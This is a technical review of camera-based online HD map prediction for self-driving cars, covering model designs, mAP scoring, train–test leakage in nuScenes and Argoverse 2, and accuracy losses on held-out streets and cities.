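# Camera-based HD map perception in places outside the training data: testing, remedies and safety assurance

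## How a car draws a map from its cameras, and how the result is scored

Online mapping predicts a detailed map of the nearby road from a vehicle's own sensors while it drives. The output is a short list of lines and shapes (lane dividers, road boundaries, pedestrian crossings) with positions in metres relative to the car. Most systems use a neural network that takes images from a ring of cameras. Engineers train the network on recorded drives through streets that already have an accurate map. Such networks score well on the standard tests but much worse in places that the training drives did not cover. This is a problem because those places often have no existing map.

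### Pre-built maps and predicted maps

A standard-definition (SD) map, such as OpenStreetMap, shows roads and how they connect, but not exactly where the lanes are. Human drivers manage with that, as Hubbertz, Han and Meisen note in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (2026), but an automated car needs more. A high-definition (HD) map adds lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings with centimetre-level detail. *VectorMapNet* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives working definitions of these elements. A road boundary separates the road from the pavement and is typically an irregular curve of any length. A lane divider separates lanes and is usually straight. A pedestrian crossing is an area with white markings, which the map stores as a polygon.

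The car needs to know where the lanes are to decide where to drive, whether it may move over, and which way the vehicle ahead is likely to go. Liu and colleagues measured how a map affects such predictions about other road users. They gave a forecasting model one second of other road users' past movement, and it proposed six possible paths for the next three seconds. The best of the six was off by 0.91 m on average with no map, 0.78 m with the human-annotated HD map, and 0.83 m with a map that VectorMapNet predicted.

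The older of the two ways to get an HD map into a car is to build the map beforehand. *HDMapNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual process, in which survey vehicles with lidar and high-end positioning equipment drive the streets, software aligns the laser scans into one large point cloud, and people annotate the lanes and crossings on it. The customer's car then estimates its position and looks up the part of the map around it. This method is accurate but expensive, and somebody has to keep the map up to date. The lookup also adds an error, which *MapTRv2* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts at about 0.4 m along the road and 0.2 m across it.

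The other way is to predict the map as the car drives. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) calls the two approaches online map retrieval and online map estimation. A retrieved map is wrong where the road has changed since the survey, or where the car has misjudged its own position. A predicted map avoids both problems, but goes wrong where the road, or the view of it, differs too much from the training data. Li and colleagues proposed their method as a simpler source of local maps for motion prediction and planning, not as a replacement for global HD maps.

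### From six images to a list of lines

MapTRv2 is a good model to trace from input to output because much later work reuses its parts or uses it as a baseline. The settings below are those Liao and colleagues used on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car.

The first step is the image encoder. The standard version of the model halves the width and height of each 1,600 × 900 pixel photograph, then passes it through ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. For each camera, the network produces a coarser grid of feature vectors, each summarising the appearance of one patch of the image, such as a painted edge, plain asphalt, a kerb or a shopfront. These features are still in perspective view (PV), the ordinary view of a camera image.

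Next the model has to place the features where they belong on the ground, in a bird's-eye view (BEV) grid. The grid reaches 30 m ahead of the car, 30 m behind it and 15 m to either side. With cells of 0.3 m, the grid is 200 × 100, or 20,000 cells. At 50 km/h, the car covers 30 m in a little over two seconds.

This step, which researchers call lifting, is hard because a photograph contains no direct measurement of distance. Lilja and colleagues sort the methods into two families. A "pulling" method starts from a point in the top-down grid, uses the camera's known position and lens geometry to compute where that point would appear in the image, and fetches the feature from there. The simplest version assumes flat ground, so it misplaces markings where the road rises or falls. For example, if a camera is 1.5 m above the road and a lane marking is 20 m ahead, where the road has risen by 0.3 m,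 the line of sight through the marking would meet a flat road at 25 m. A marking 1.75 m to the side of the camera would then be placed about 2.2 m to the side. Liu and colleagues reduced this error by projecting onto four planes, at heights of −1, 0, 1 and 2 m, and using the network to combine the results.

A "pushing" method projects features from the image out into the scene. For each image location, the network predicts a probability distribution over possible depths and spreads the feature along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. MapTRv2 uses this method, with lidar depth measurements as an extra training signal. The trained model runs on cameras alone.

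The last stage is a transformer decoder, which turns the grid into lines. A transformer is a network whose parts exchange information through "attention", a kind of weighted lookup in which the data determine the weights. Here the parts are queries: learned vectors that act as empty slots for the answer. MapTRv2 has 50 element queries, one for each line or shape it could report, and 20 point queries that all the elements share. Adding them in pairs gives one query for every point of every element:

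q(i, j) = q_element(i) + q_point(j), with i from 1 to 50 and j from 1 to 20.

The 1,000 combined queries pass through six layers. In each layer, the queries first exchange information, which helps keep the points of each line aligned. Each query then samples the BEV grid around its point's estimated position and updates that estimate. After the last layer, every slot holds 20 ordered points and a score for each class (divider, boundary, crossing). There are more slots than lines in an ordinary scene, so many slots get low scores, and the car's software can keep only the high-scoring ones. The whole process runs about 14 times a second on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

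Training needs a rule for comparing 50 predictions with the true map, which the software cuts out of the dataset's HD map around the car's recorded position. An assignment algorithm pairs each true element with the one prediction that fits it best in class and position, and the leftover slots learn to output "no object". There is a subtlety about order. A divider drawn from front to back is the same divider as one drawn from back to front, and a crossing may start at any corner and run either way round. Liao and colleagues therefore accept 2 orderings for a 20-point line and 40 for a 20-point polygon, and compare the prediction with whichever fits best. Insisting on one fixed order cost 4.1 points of accuracy overall and 7.1 on crossings. The training loss is then a weighted sum:

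loss = 2 × (class error) + 5 × (distance between paired points) + 0.005 × (error in the direction of the segments),

plus auxiliary terms such as the depth signal.

This loss doesn't specify which part of the image the network should use. Paint and kerbs help to reduce the error, but so does anything else that correlates with a particular road layout in the training drives. Liu and colleagues report that VectorMapNet predicts map elements in places hidden from every camera. They take this as a sign of scene understanding, but also list it as a limitation because it makes the output harder to interpret. Both views seem right, since some of the predicted map is close to a measurement and some is an educated guess based on roads in the training data, and the output doesn't show which is which.

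### How the models developed

Five models come up again and again as baselines:

- HDMapNet (2021) labelled each cell of the top-down grid as divider, boundary, crossing or nothing, and then grouped the labelled cells into lines with hand-written rules.
- VectorMapNet (2022) was the first to output lines directly from end to end, drawing the points of each line one after another, which made it slow.
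- MapTR, which Liao, Chen and colleagues introduced in *MapTR* (2022), predicts all points of all elements at once and was the first to run in real time.
- MapTRv2 (2023) kept that design and added the depth signal, a cheaper form of attention and a training scheme that converges faster.
- StreamMapNet, from Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StreamMapNet*, carries a memory from frame to frame, so that a passing lorry does not erase a line the cameras saw a moment ago, and extends the mapped area to 100 × 50 m.

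A 2023 comparison by Liao and colleagues reports nuScenes scores of 23.0, 46.0, 58.7 and 68.7 for the camera-only versions of the first four models, on the usual 0-to-100 accuracy scale. These scores use the original split, the division into training and test data published with the dataset, in which most test locations also appear in the training data. They are therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a new district, although they fairly record progress on the benchmark.

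The newest designs do without the top-down grid. In 2023 Liao and colleagues found that removing it lowered MapTRv2's score on nuScenes by 12 points. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, point out that map elements fill only 4.27% of the mapped area on nuScenes and 2.65% on Argoverse 2, the other main dataset, so most of the grid holds nothing useful. They replace its 20,000 cells with 1,200 learned vectors and report better accuracy and speed than MapTRv2. Their model takes no camera positions or lens data as input. It learns how the image relates to the ground entirely from examples, which makes it less sensitive to a camera that has shifted slightly. It is unclear whether the model would work on a car with a quite different set of cameras, since the geometry is now encoded in the trained weights.

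### nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Training and testing both require camera recordings paired with an HD map. Few public datasets provide these, and nearly all published results come from two of those datasets.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Boston and Singapore | six US cities |
| Area covered | about 5 km² | about 17 km² |
| Driving sequences | 1,000, about 20 s each | 1,000, about 15 s each |
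| Annotated frames | 40,000 (2 per second) | about 158,000 (10 per second) |
| Cameras used | 6 | 7 |
| Map | flat (2D) | with height (3D) |

The areas are small compared with Boston's roughly 125 km² of land. The number of frames also overstates the variety, because consecutive frames show nearly the same piece of road, and a car waiting at a red light records the same junction repeatedly. When Lilja and colleagues divided the ground into cells 60 m across, Argoverse 2 occupied only 1.7 times as many cells as nuScenes, despite having nearly four times the frames. The cities also contribute unequally. Boston supplies 55% of the nuScenes samples, while Miami and Pittsburgh each supply about 35% of Argoverse 2, leaving less than a third for the other four cities together.

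Both datasets were built mainly for detecting objects and forecasting their motion. If a test drive goes down a street that a training drive also used, it matters little for detecting cars, since the traffic will be different, but it matters for mapping because the lanes will be the same.

### Scoring a predicted line

To score a prediction, one first needs a distance between two lines. The standard choice is the Chamfer distance. The evaluation software places evenly spaced points along both lines (Liu and colleagues use 100 on each). For every point on the predicted line it finds the nearest point on the true line, and averages those distances. It then does the same from the true line to the predicted one, and takes the mean of the two averages. In the form that both Liu and colleagues and Hubbertz and colleagues use, for point sets P and Q:

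D(P, Q) = ½ × (average over p in P of the distance from p to its nearest q + average over q in Q of the distance from q to its nearest p).

Suppose a lane divider runs straight ahead for 30 m and the model draws a parallel line of the same length, 0.8 m too far to the left. Each sampled point's nearest counterpart is directly opposite, 0.8 m away, so both averages and the Chamfer distance are 0.8 m.

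Evaluations usually apply distance thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m to decide whether a prediction is correct. The shifted divider fails at 0.5 m and passes at the other two.

The next step is average precision (AP), which the software computes separately for each class and each threshold. It collects, say, all divider predictions in the test set and ranks them by the model's confidence. Going down the list, it keeps track of precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true dividers found so far). AP is the average of the precision over different levels of recall; Li and colleagues used ten levels, from 0.1 to 1.0. A model earns a high AP by finding most of the dividers and by giving its false alarms low confidence. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the three classes and the three thresholds:

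mAP = 1/9 × (sum of AP over the 3 classes and 3 thresholds),

which papers multiply by 100.

Models with very different faults can get similar average scores. A model that finds every divider in the test set with no false alarms, but draws each one 0.8 m to the side, would have a divider AP of 0 at the strict threshold and 100 at the other two, for an average of 67. A model that draws two thirds of the dividers perfectly and misses the rest would also score somewhere in the sixties. The two would call for very different precautions in a car, so anyone judging a system for a particular district should ask for the AP at each threshold.

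An error of 0.8 m is as large as the gap on each side of a 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m wide lane. If the model shifts one divider outwards by 0.8 m and places the other correctly, the lane appears 4.3 m wide. A car that centres itself in that lane drives 0.4 m off the true centre, which halves the gap on that side. If both dividers shift 0.8 m the same way, the car's wheels are on the line. If both shift 1.5 m, which still counts as "correct" at the loosest threshold, 0.7 m of the car is in the next lane. These figures describe the geometry of the error and don't predict a crash, because real planning software does more than aim for the middle. An error of 0.8 m is also four times the sideways error that Liao and colleagues attribute to pre-built maps.

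The averaging in the Chamfer distance can also hide errors. If a model draws a 60 m divider exactly for 54 m but places the last 6 m of it 4 m to the side, as might happen where an exit lane splits off, the distance is about 0.4 m, which passes even the strict threshold. The Chamfer distance also ignores the order of the points along a line, which the Fréchet distance, an alternative measure, takes into account.

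The reference map can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues show a junction where VectorMapNet detected two real pedestrian crossings that the annotators had missed. The metric counts such correct detections as false positives. A team that commissions its own test map for a new city should expect some omissions like these, and should check a sample of the apparent errors by eye before attributing them to the model.

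Scores from different papers are comparable only if the set-up matches. The original HDMapNet paper defines the distance as the sum of the two averages and uses thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 m. The divider above is 1.6 m off by that formula and fails all three thresholds. The mapped area and the length of training also affect scores. When Yuan and colleagues enlarged the area from 60 × 30 m to 100 × 50 m in tests on new Argoverse 2 locations, MapTR fell from 51.1 to 40.2 mAP and StreamMapNet from 58.1 to 51.2. MapTRv2 scores 61.5 on the original nuScenes split after 24 passes through the training data and 68.7 after 110.

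### What changes in another city

These scores describe performance on one set of streets. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ statistically from its training data. In training, the network learns to predict the true map, y, from the camera images, x, over the combinations that occur in the training drives. A new place can change how often each kind of image or road layout occurs, or it can change the relation between the two, so that the same visual cue stands for something else.

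Road markings can do all three. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic. In Singapore that line is white, and yellow lines along the kerb restrict parking. A network trained only on Boston could learn that yellow paint marks a divider, which would mislead it in Singapore. Markings also vary in wear and quantity, and many residential streets have none.

Kerbs matter because they define the road boundary. Some districts have raised stone kerbs, while others have a painted edge line, a drainage channel or a strip of grass. Lane widths matter most where the paint is faint and the network guesses the position of dividers from the typical lane width. If that width is 3.5 m and the local lanes are 3.0 m wide, the first divider from the kerb will be half a metre out and the second a full metre. A change of driving side mirrors the whole scene, including oncoming traffic, turning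 lanes and slip roads at junctions. Of the two datasets, only nuScenes contains both driving sides, with right-hand traffic in Boston and left-hand traffic in Singapore, so tests within Argoverse 2 cannot reveal problems caused by a change of side.

Junction layouts vary more than straight roads do. A network trained on right-angled crossings with traffic lights may have had few examples of roundabouts or five-way junctions. Lane dividers also stop at junctions, so the cameras have the least paint to detect there. Buildings are not part of the map, but they fill much of every image. A distinctive façade in the training data can be as good a clue to the lanes in front of it as the lanes themselves, and the network loses that clue on a new street.

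How many of these things change at once depends on how far the car goes. A new street in a familiar city brings new buildings and perhaps an unfamiliar layout, but the road paint, kerbs and rules mostly stay the same. In a new city, nearly everything can change. Lilja and colleagues treat these as separate problems, which they call near and far extrapolation, and argue that far extrapolation should be the field's main long-term target. A developer moving into the next district of a city it already serves faces something closer to near extrapolation and needs a test designed for that.

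## Dividing the data so that the test streets are new

Testing how a model performs on new streets requires keeping those streets out of its training data. The original splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 don't do this. Several research groups have redrawn them, and the new splits differ in how far the test streets are from the training streets.

### Why the original splits leak

In both datasets, each drive belongs entirely to the training set, the validation set (used to compare versions of a model) or the test set (used for the final score). This keeps the same lorry at the same spot from appearing in both training and test data.

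Dividing the data by recording can still put the same street in both the training and test sets, because the recording cars often returned to streets they had already driven. One 60 m cell of Argoverse 2 contains 1,398 frames, about as many as nine full recordings.

Lilja and colleagues, in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the leak by counting the validation and test samples that lay less than 5 m from a training sample. A sample here is one set of simultaneous camera images with its map. On nuScenes, 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples were that close. On Argoverse 2, the shares were 45.0% and 41.9%.

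The usual map window reaches 30 m ahead and 30 m behind, so two samples 5 m apart in the same lane, roughly a car's length, share eleven twelfths of their mapped area. Their correct maps are nearly the same, apart from a 5 m shift. If one sample is used for training and the other for testing, a network can score well by recognising a building or a traffic sign and reproducing the memorised map with its position adjusted.

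In an example from Lilja and colleagues, MapTR trained on the original nuScenes split drew a branch to a parallel road that no camera could see, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. The same model missed both after training on a split without the leak. Such examples suggest memorisation but don't prove it in each case. In an Argoverse 2 example, the model drew a divider where the images showed none, and Lilja and colleagues concede that it could have inferred the line from the road's width and the annotators' habits.

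### Drawing the boundary on the ground

Ecologists dealt with this problem earlier. If someone predicts forest biomass from satellite images and tests the predictions on randomly chosen plots, many of those plots will lie right beside training plots and share their soil and climate. The test is then a poor guide to accuracy in a forest elsewhere. Spatial cross-validation divides the terrain into blocks and holds out whole blocks for testing. Lilja and colleagues cite a 2017 article in *Ecography* by David Roberts and colleagues, which warned that tests on non-independent data can favour complex models. Yuan and colleagues raise a similar concern about online mapping, where a larger image network can memorise more and so its score can benefit more when test locations overlap with training locations.

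Most online mapping results now use one of four data splits. Yuan and colleagues introduced the StreamMapNet split, and Lilja and colleagues introduced the near split and the city split.

| Split | What stays together | Sets | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | each recording | training, validation, test | the traffic, but often not the street |
| StreamMapNet | each recording, assigned by location | training, validation | the street |
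| Near | each hand-drawn region | training, validation, test | the street |
| City | each city, or district of Singapore | training, validation (two or three versions) | the city or district |

The near split is the most carefully documented of these, and a team could follow the same steps with its own recordings:

1. Measure the existing overlap. For each validation or test sample v, compute d(v) = min over t in T of dist(v, t), where T is the training set and dist is the distance on the ground. Report the share of samples below a stated threshold.
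2. Draw regions on the city maps by hand. Lilja and colleagues aimed for 70% of the samples in training and 15% each in validation and testing. They drew many small regions, so that every set would contain residential, commercial and industrial streets. In Boston's Seaport, for example, the industrial streets to the south differ from those to the north-west in their buildings, lane widths, number of lanes and frequency of crossings. A test set from the south alone would mix the effect of industrial streets with the effect of new ones.
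3. Balance the conditions. On nuScenes, each set has about the same proportions of rain and clear weather, and of day and night. Argoverse 2 carries no such labels, so there Lilja and colleagues concentrated on the mix of zones.
4. Decide what to do with recordings that cross a border. The nuScenes drives are so entangled that keeping each one whole would force the regions to be large. Lilja and colleagues cut some of them in two at the border, across the direction of travel. Each part is still continuous, so a model with a memory between frames can use it. Argoverse 2 needed no cuts.
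5. Measure the overlap again. On nuScenes it fell to 0.9% of validation samples and 1.1% of test samples, and on Argoverse 2 to zero.

A 5 m threshold finds near-duplicates but misses partial overlap. Two windows that each reach 30 m ahead and behind share some road until the cars are 60 m apart. Lilja and colleagues therefore deleted every nuScenes validation and test sample within 60 m of a training sample and re-evaluated four models. No score changed by more than half a point, so overlap along the borders between training and evaluation areas has little effect on scores for this split. For a model that maps 50 m ahead and behind, the equivalent check would use 100 m.

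Lilja and colleagues made no attempt to thin out near-identical frames inside the training set.

### Earlier splits within the same cities

The problem was known before most of today's models existed. Roddick and Cipolla (2020), in *Predicting Semantic Map Representations from Images using Pyramid Occupancy Networks*, noticed that nuScenes and the first Argoverse dataset each had some of the same road segments in training and validation. They removed the overlap by moving whole recordings between training and validation, while balancing locations, objects and weather. The paper describes this in only two sentences, and most later work on online mapping kept the original splits.

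Yuan and colleagues reused Roddick and Cipolla's division of nuScenes and made a new one only for Argoverse 2. Both divisions have 700 recordings for training and 150 for validation. Together they are called the "StreamMapNet split". *MemFusionMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits the nuScenes division to Roddick and Cipolla and the Argoverse 2 division to Yuan and colleagues, and calls the pair the "new splits". Other papers call it "region-based" or "geographical". Readers could mistake these names for separate tests.

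Lilja and colleagues object that Roddick and Cipolla's division follows large, visually uniform neighbourhoods, which limits the variety within each set, and that it discards samples from the original test set. The evidence for the first objection is mixed. Hubbertz and colleagues compared road layouts and found more variety in the StreamMapNet training set than in the near training set on both datasets. But they measured only the shapes of map elements, so the StreamMapNet split could still contain fewer types of neighbourhood.

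The lack of a separate test set is a more serious weakness. With only two sets, developers choose between versions of a model using the same streets that they use for the published score. Lilja and colleagues consider a third set essential, because a score is unbiased only if nobody has tuned the model to the data behind it. One possible defence of using two sets is that all the maps are public, so nobody can keep a public test set secret. A company that tests on its own recordings can keep its test set secret by withholding the test district from the people who train the model.

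### How much the StreamMapNet split still overlaps

Published figures for the overlap remaining in this split of nuScenes are 11%, 2.1% and 0%. They differ mainly because they are based on two definitions of overlap.

The 11% appears in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, which presents a mapping model called UIGenMap. It is the share of locations within 30 m of a validation vehicle that are also within 30 m of a training vehicle. By this measure, the original splits overlap by 85% on nuScenes and 54% on Argoverse 2, and the StreamMapNet split of Argoverse 2 overlaps by 0%.

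The two lower figures, 2.1% from Zheng and colleagues and 0% from Hubbertz and colleagues, are the shares of validation samples within 5 m of a training sample. This is a much looser test than the one based on ground area. If a validation car is 40 m from the nearest training position, the circles of 30 m radius around the two positions share about 22% of their area, but the validation sample is not counted because it is more than 5 m away. The same split can therefore have an overlap of 11% by ground area and 0% by samples.

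That doesn't account for the difference between 2.1% and 0%, since the threshold is the same, and neither paper explains it. The two papers' figures for the original and near splits of nuScenes agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. The disputed share is also small, about 125 of roughly 6,000 validation samples, or as many as three recordings contain. A few recordings assigned differently in one group's files would be enough to produce the difference, though this is a guess.

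The StreamMapNet split of nuScenes has few or no near-duplicates, but the training set also covers about a tenth of the validation ground. Anyone who relies on the split should compute d(v) on their own copy of the files. Deleting the samples within 60 m, as Lilja and colleagues did for the near split, would show whether the shared ground affects the score.

### Holding out whole cities

A split within the same cities can't test the effect of differences between cities. *UniFusion* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing nuScenes by city to "avoid overfitting and show the ability of generalization". Its setting also extends the mapped area to 160 × 100 m and changes the grid cell size and line thickness, so a lower score than in an older setting can't be attributed to the new city alone. There was also only one such division, so the result depended on which places happened to be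 in the test set.

To address the last point, Lilja and colleagues provide several versions of their city split, called folds. The developer trains a new model for each fold and tests it on the places that fold leaves out of training.

| Dataset and fold | Training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes A | Boston; One-North | Queenstown; Holland Village |
| nuScenes B | Boston; Queenstown; Holland Village | One-North |
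| Argoverse 2 A | Miami; Pittsburgh | the other four cities |
| Argoverse 2 B | Miami; the other four cities | Pittsburgh |
| Argoverse 2 C | Pittsburgh; the other four cities | Miami |

Because the cities contribute unequally, Lilja and colleagues combined them to get folds of similar size, with roughly 70% of the data for training.

The score to report is the mean over the folds:

cross-validated mAP = (1/K) × (mAP on fold 1 + … + mAP on fold K), with K = 2 for nuScenes and K = 3 for Argoverse 2.

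Averaging over folds matters because cities differ in difficulty, and the ranking of two models can change from one fold to another. On nuScenes fold A, Lilja and colleagues measured 21.8 mAP for MapTRv2 and 19.3 for StreamMapNet. On fold B, StreamMapNet led by 23.2 to 20.9. Their averages are nearly equal, at 21.4 for MapTRv2 and 21.3 for StreamMapNet. StreamMapNet's scores also varied across the three Argoverse 2 folds, at 42.3, 50.1 and 47.4.

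All four models that Lilja and colleagues tested did worst on Argoverse 2 fold A. This fold has the most training frames, but they come from two cities, while the other folds train on five. Perhaps the variety of cities matters more than the number of frames. But the held-out cities also differ between folds, so the results can't show whether a low score comes from the training data or from harder test cities. Publishing each fold's score beside the mean is therefore worthwhile, especially for developers who care about one particular city.

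Despite the name "city split", the nuScenes folds never test a wholly new city. Both folds train on Boston plus part of Singapore and test on another part of Singapore, because leaving out Boston would shrink the training set to less than half of the data. The training data therefore already includes Singapore's road markings and left-hand traffic. The folds more closely resemble a developer's expansion from one district to the next and are useful for testing that, but only Argoverse 2 holds out complete cities.

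A stricter nuScenes test would be to train on Boston alone and test on all of Singapore, or the reverse. This would leave fewer training samples than in either published fold, and the driving side would change along with the city. Without further tests, it would be hard to tell which of these differences caused a bad result.

### How a sound split can still mislead

Tuning on the test region is the easiest mistake to make, because a team can do it without meaning to. Suppose a team trains twenty equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the twenty scores will be about 0.9 points above the models' true level on average. This is small compared with the gap between familiar and new streets, but close to the margins by which new models beat old ones. Zheng and colleagues' model, for instance, beats the next-best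 model by 1.6 and 1.1 points on the two original splits.

The city split is vulnerable to this problem because its folds have no separate test set. One solution is to reserve part of the training cities for tuning and score the held-out city only once, at the end. Pre-trained parts need the same care, because an image encoder that learned to predict maps on the original split may already have been trained on the test streets. Using the new split for the main training doesn't undo that.

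Another common shortcut is to report only one fold. The UIGenMap supplement lists a single city division for each dataset, and both divisions use the training cities of fold A. UIGenMap's results can therefore be compared with other models' results on fold A, but not with the cross-validated means of Lilja and colleagues. On Argoverse 2, comparing them with those means would put UIGenMap at a disadvantage, because fold A is the hardest for the models Lilja and colleagues tested.

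Comparing scores across splits causes larger errors. On nuScenes, Zheng and colleagues report 77.7 mAP for their model on the original split, 45.8 on the StreamMapNet split and 35.3 on the near split. They list a competing model, MapTracker, at 40.3 on the StreamMapNet split. Comparing that 40.3 with the 35.3 would make MapTracker look better, although it scores 5.5 points lower when both models are tested on the same streets. No fixed correction can convert scores from one split to the other, because the gap between them varies. Zheng and colleagues' model scores 10.5 points higher on the StreamMapNet split than on the near split, but MapTRv2 scores only 3.6 points higher in the runs of Hubbertz and colleagues.

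## How far accuracy falls on new streets and in new cities

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that models that draw maps from camera images keep only about a third of their accuracy on new streets in nuScenes, and about four fifths in Argoverse 2. Lilja and colleagues trained each of four models twice with its published settings, once on the original split and once on the near split, which tests on new streets. They scored each version on the held-out data of its own split. On the near split, MapTRv2's test score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. On the city split, which tests on new cities, it averaged 21.4 mAP on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

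The experiment changed how researchers test these models. Zheng and colleagues, for example, use the near split as their main benchmark and report scores on the original split only in an appendix.

| Dataset | Model | Original, validation | Original, test | Near, validation | Near, test | City, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | VectorMapNet | 43.2 | 54.8 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| nuScenes | MapTR | 48.8 | 59.9 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 14.9 |
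| nuScenes | MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 72.7 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| nuScenes | StreamMapNet | 62.6 | 74.4 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | VectorMapNet | 44.0 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTR | 63.6 | 62.1 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| Argoverse 2 | StreamMapNet | 61.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

Papers quote different columns of this table. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2 scores 61.5 on the validation set and 72.7 on the test set, and the corresponding near-split scores are 26.7 and 26.2. Most later papers use the validation columns. The city folds have only one evaluation set each, and their averages are also best compared with the validation columns. VectorMapNet's printed score of 21.1 on the first Argoverse 2 fold is doubtful because its class scores average 17.3, which would lower its city average from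 24.0 to 22.8.

The gap between validation and test scores on the original splits may be a sign of the leak. On nuScenes, a larger share of test samples than validation samples lies beside a training sample, and the test scores are higher. On Argoverse 2, the share is smaller for test samples, and their scores are lower.

Changing the sensors or the size of the network didn't prevent the fall. A version of MapTRv2 with lidar fell from 65.8 to 20.1 on the nuScenes test sets. MapTR with a smaller image network, ResNet18, fell from 42.4 to 11.1. It kept 26% of its score, while the ResNet50 version kept 33%. This is some evidence that larger networks don't depend more on memorised streets, although the ResNet50 version lost more points.

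Hubbertz and colleagues trained MapTRv2 independently and got similar results. Their validation scores fell from 61.0 to 25.0 on nuScenes and from 64.0 to 49.5 on Argoverse 2. The median error, measured as the Fréchet distance between each true map element and its best-fitting prediction, rose from 1.94 m to 4.07 m on nuScenes and from 1.77 m to 2.40 m on Argoverse 2.

### Were the new test streets just harder?

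The two splits have different test streets, so some of the fall could come from harder streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, avoided this problem by comparing models on the same scenes. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving models, some of which also draw a map. Its recordings come from Boston, Singapore, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. Poh and colleagues trained one version of each model on NAVSIM's original split and another on a geographic split, then tested both on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. For about 85% of those scenes, the original split's training data included another drive past the same place.

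The maps were scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either one covers. Latent TransFuser, a camera-only model, scored 0.253 for lane centre lines after training on the original split and 0.092 after training on the geographic one. For the road surface, it scored 0.616 and 0.470. The two training sets contain different proportions of each city, which may explain a little of the difference, but the test streets can't explain any of it.

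Poh and colleagues also retrained SparseDrive, a driving model that outputs map lines, on the near split of nuScenes. Its map score fell 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3, while its score for detecting vehicles and other objects fell by about a fifth. Harder streets might explain a drop of a fifth in both scores, but they would not explain most of the drop in the map score.

### Is nuScenes simply too small?

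Another objection is that the result only shows that nuScenes has too few streets to learn from. Lilja and colleagues partly agree, concluding that nuScenes is too small for training current mapping models. Yuan and colleagues likewise attribute the higher scores on Argoverse 2 to its more diverse locations.

The much smaller fall on Argoverse 2 supports this view, and so does an experiment with extra training data. Lilja and colleagues added the near split's validation samples to the training set, which made it about 20% larger, and retested the models on the test set. MapTRv2 gained 2.5 points on nuScenes and 0.7 on Argoverse 2, while MapTR gained 1.9 and 1.4. The added samples came from other streets, whereas using four times as many frames from the same nuScenes streets raised MapTRv2's near-split scores by at most 0.7 points.

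But the fall on Argoverse 2 also looks small because its original split leaks less, so the original score was already partly a score on new streets. As a rough correction, suppose that the original test score is an average of the accuracy on familiar streets, F, and the accuracy on new streets, weighted by the share of test samples within 5 m of a training sample. Suppose also that the near-split score is a fair estimate of the accuracy on new streets. For MapTRv2:

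nuScenes: 0.855 × F + 0.145 × 26.2 = 72.7, so F ≈ 81

Argoverse 2: 0.419 × F + 0.581 × 55.2 = 65.3, so F ≈ 79

On this estimate, the model scores about 80 on familiar streets in both datasets, and its score on new streets is about 54 points lower in nuScenes and 24 points lower in Argoverse 2. The published drop of 10 points on Argoverse 2 would then be less than half the actual drop. These figures are rough, because mAP doesn't average exactly like this and the 5 m limit is arbitrary. Results from *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), a model that also uses aerial images, give some support to the assumption about new streets. It scored 54.0 on the samples from the original nuScenes split that lie outside the training area, and 54.7 on a split without overlap.

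The number of training samples can't fully explain the drop in accuracy in held-out cities. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scores 53.1 on the near split, with about 110,000 training samples, and 45.5 on the city folds, with 101,000 to 110,000. On nuScenes, its score falls from 26.7 on the near split to 21.4 on the city folds, even though the city folds have slightly more training samples. Data from many more cities might close the gap, but neither dataset is large enough to test that.

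A model may sometimes do worse in a new city because its training data lack images of that city, with or without a map. In *Exploring Semi-Supervised Learning for Online Mapping*, Lilja, Wallin and colleagues (2024) took a model that labels grid cells, trained it on other Argoverse 2 cities and tested it in Pittsburgh. Adding unlabelled recordings from Pittsburgh to the training data cut the performance gap from 5 points of IoU to 0.5.

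### Design choices that mattered less on new streets

Researchers chose many features of these models by comparing scores on the original split. Lilja and colleagues repeated some of those comparisons on the near split.

One design choice is how to project image features onto the top-down grid. The MapTR paper found a "pulling" method called GKT to be the best. On new nuScenes streets, MapTR scored 19.0 with GKT, 20.6 with BEVFormer (another pulling method) and 21.0 with LSS, the "pushing" method that MapTRv2 uses. On new Argoverse 2 streets the order was reversed, with GKT at 48.0, BEVFormer at 47.7 and LSS at 47.3. The differences are small and inconsistent, so no method is clearly best. LSS also beat GKT on the original split when Lilja and colleagues ran the test, so the new streets aren't the only reason the conclusion changed.

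The choice of projection method still made a large difference in models that label grid cells. On the nuScenes near test set, a simple projection that assumes flat ground scored 24.2 IoU, while GKT scored 12.3 and CVT scored 7.7.

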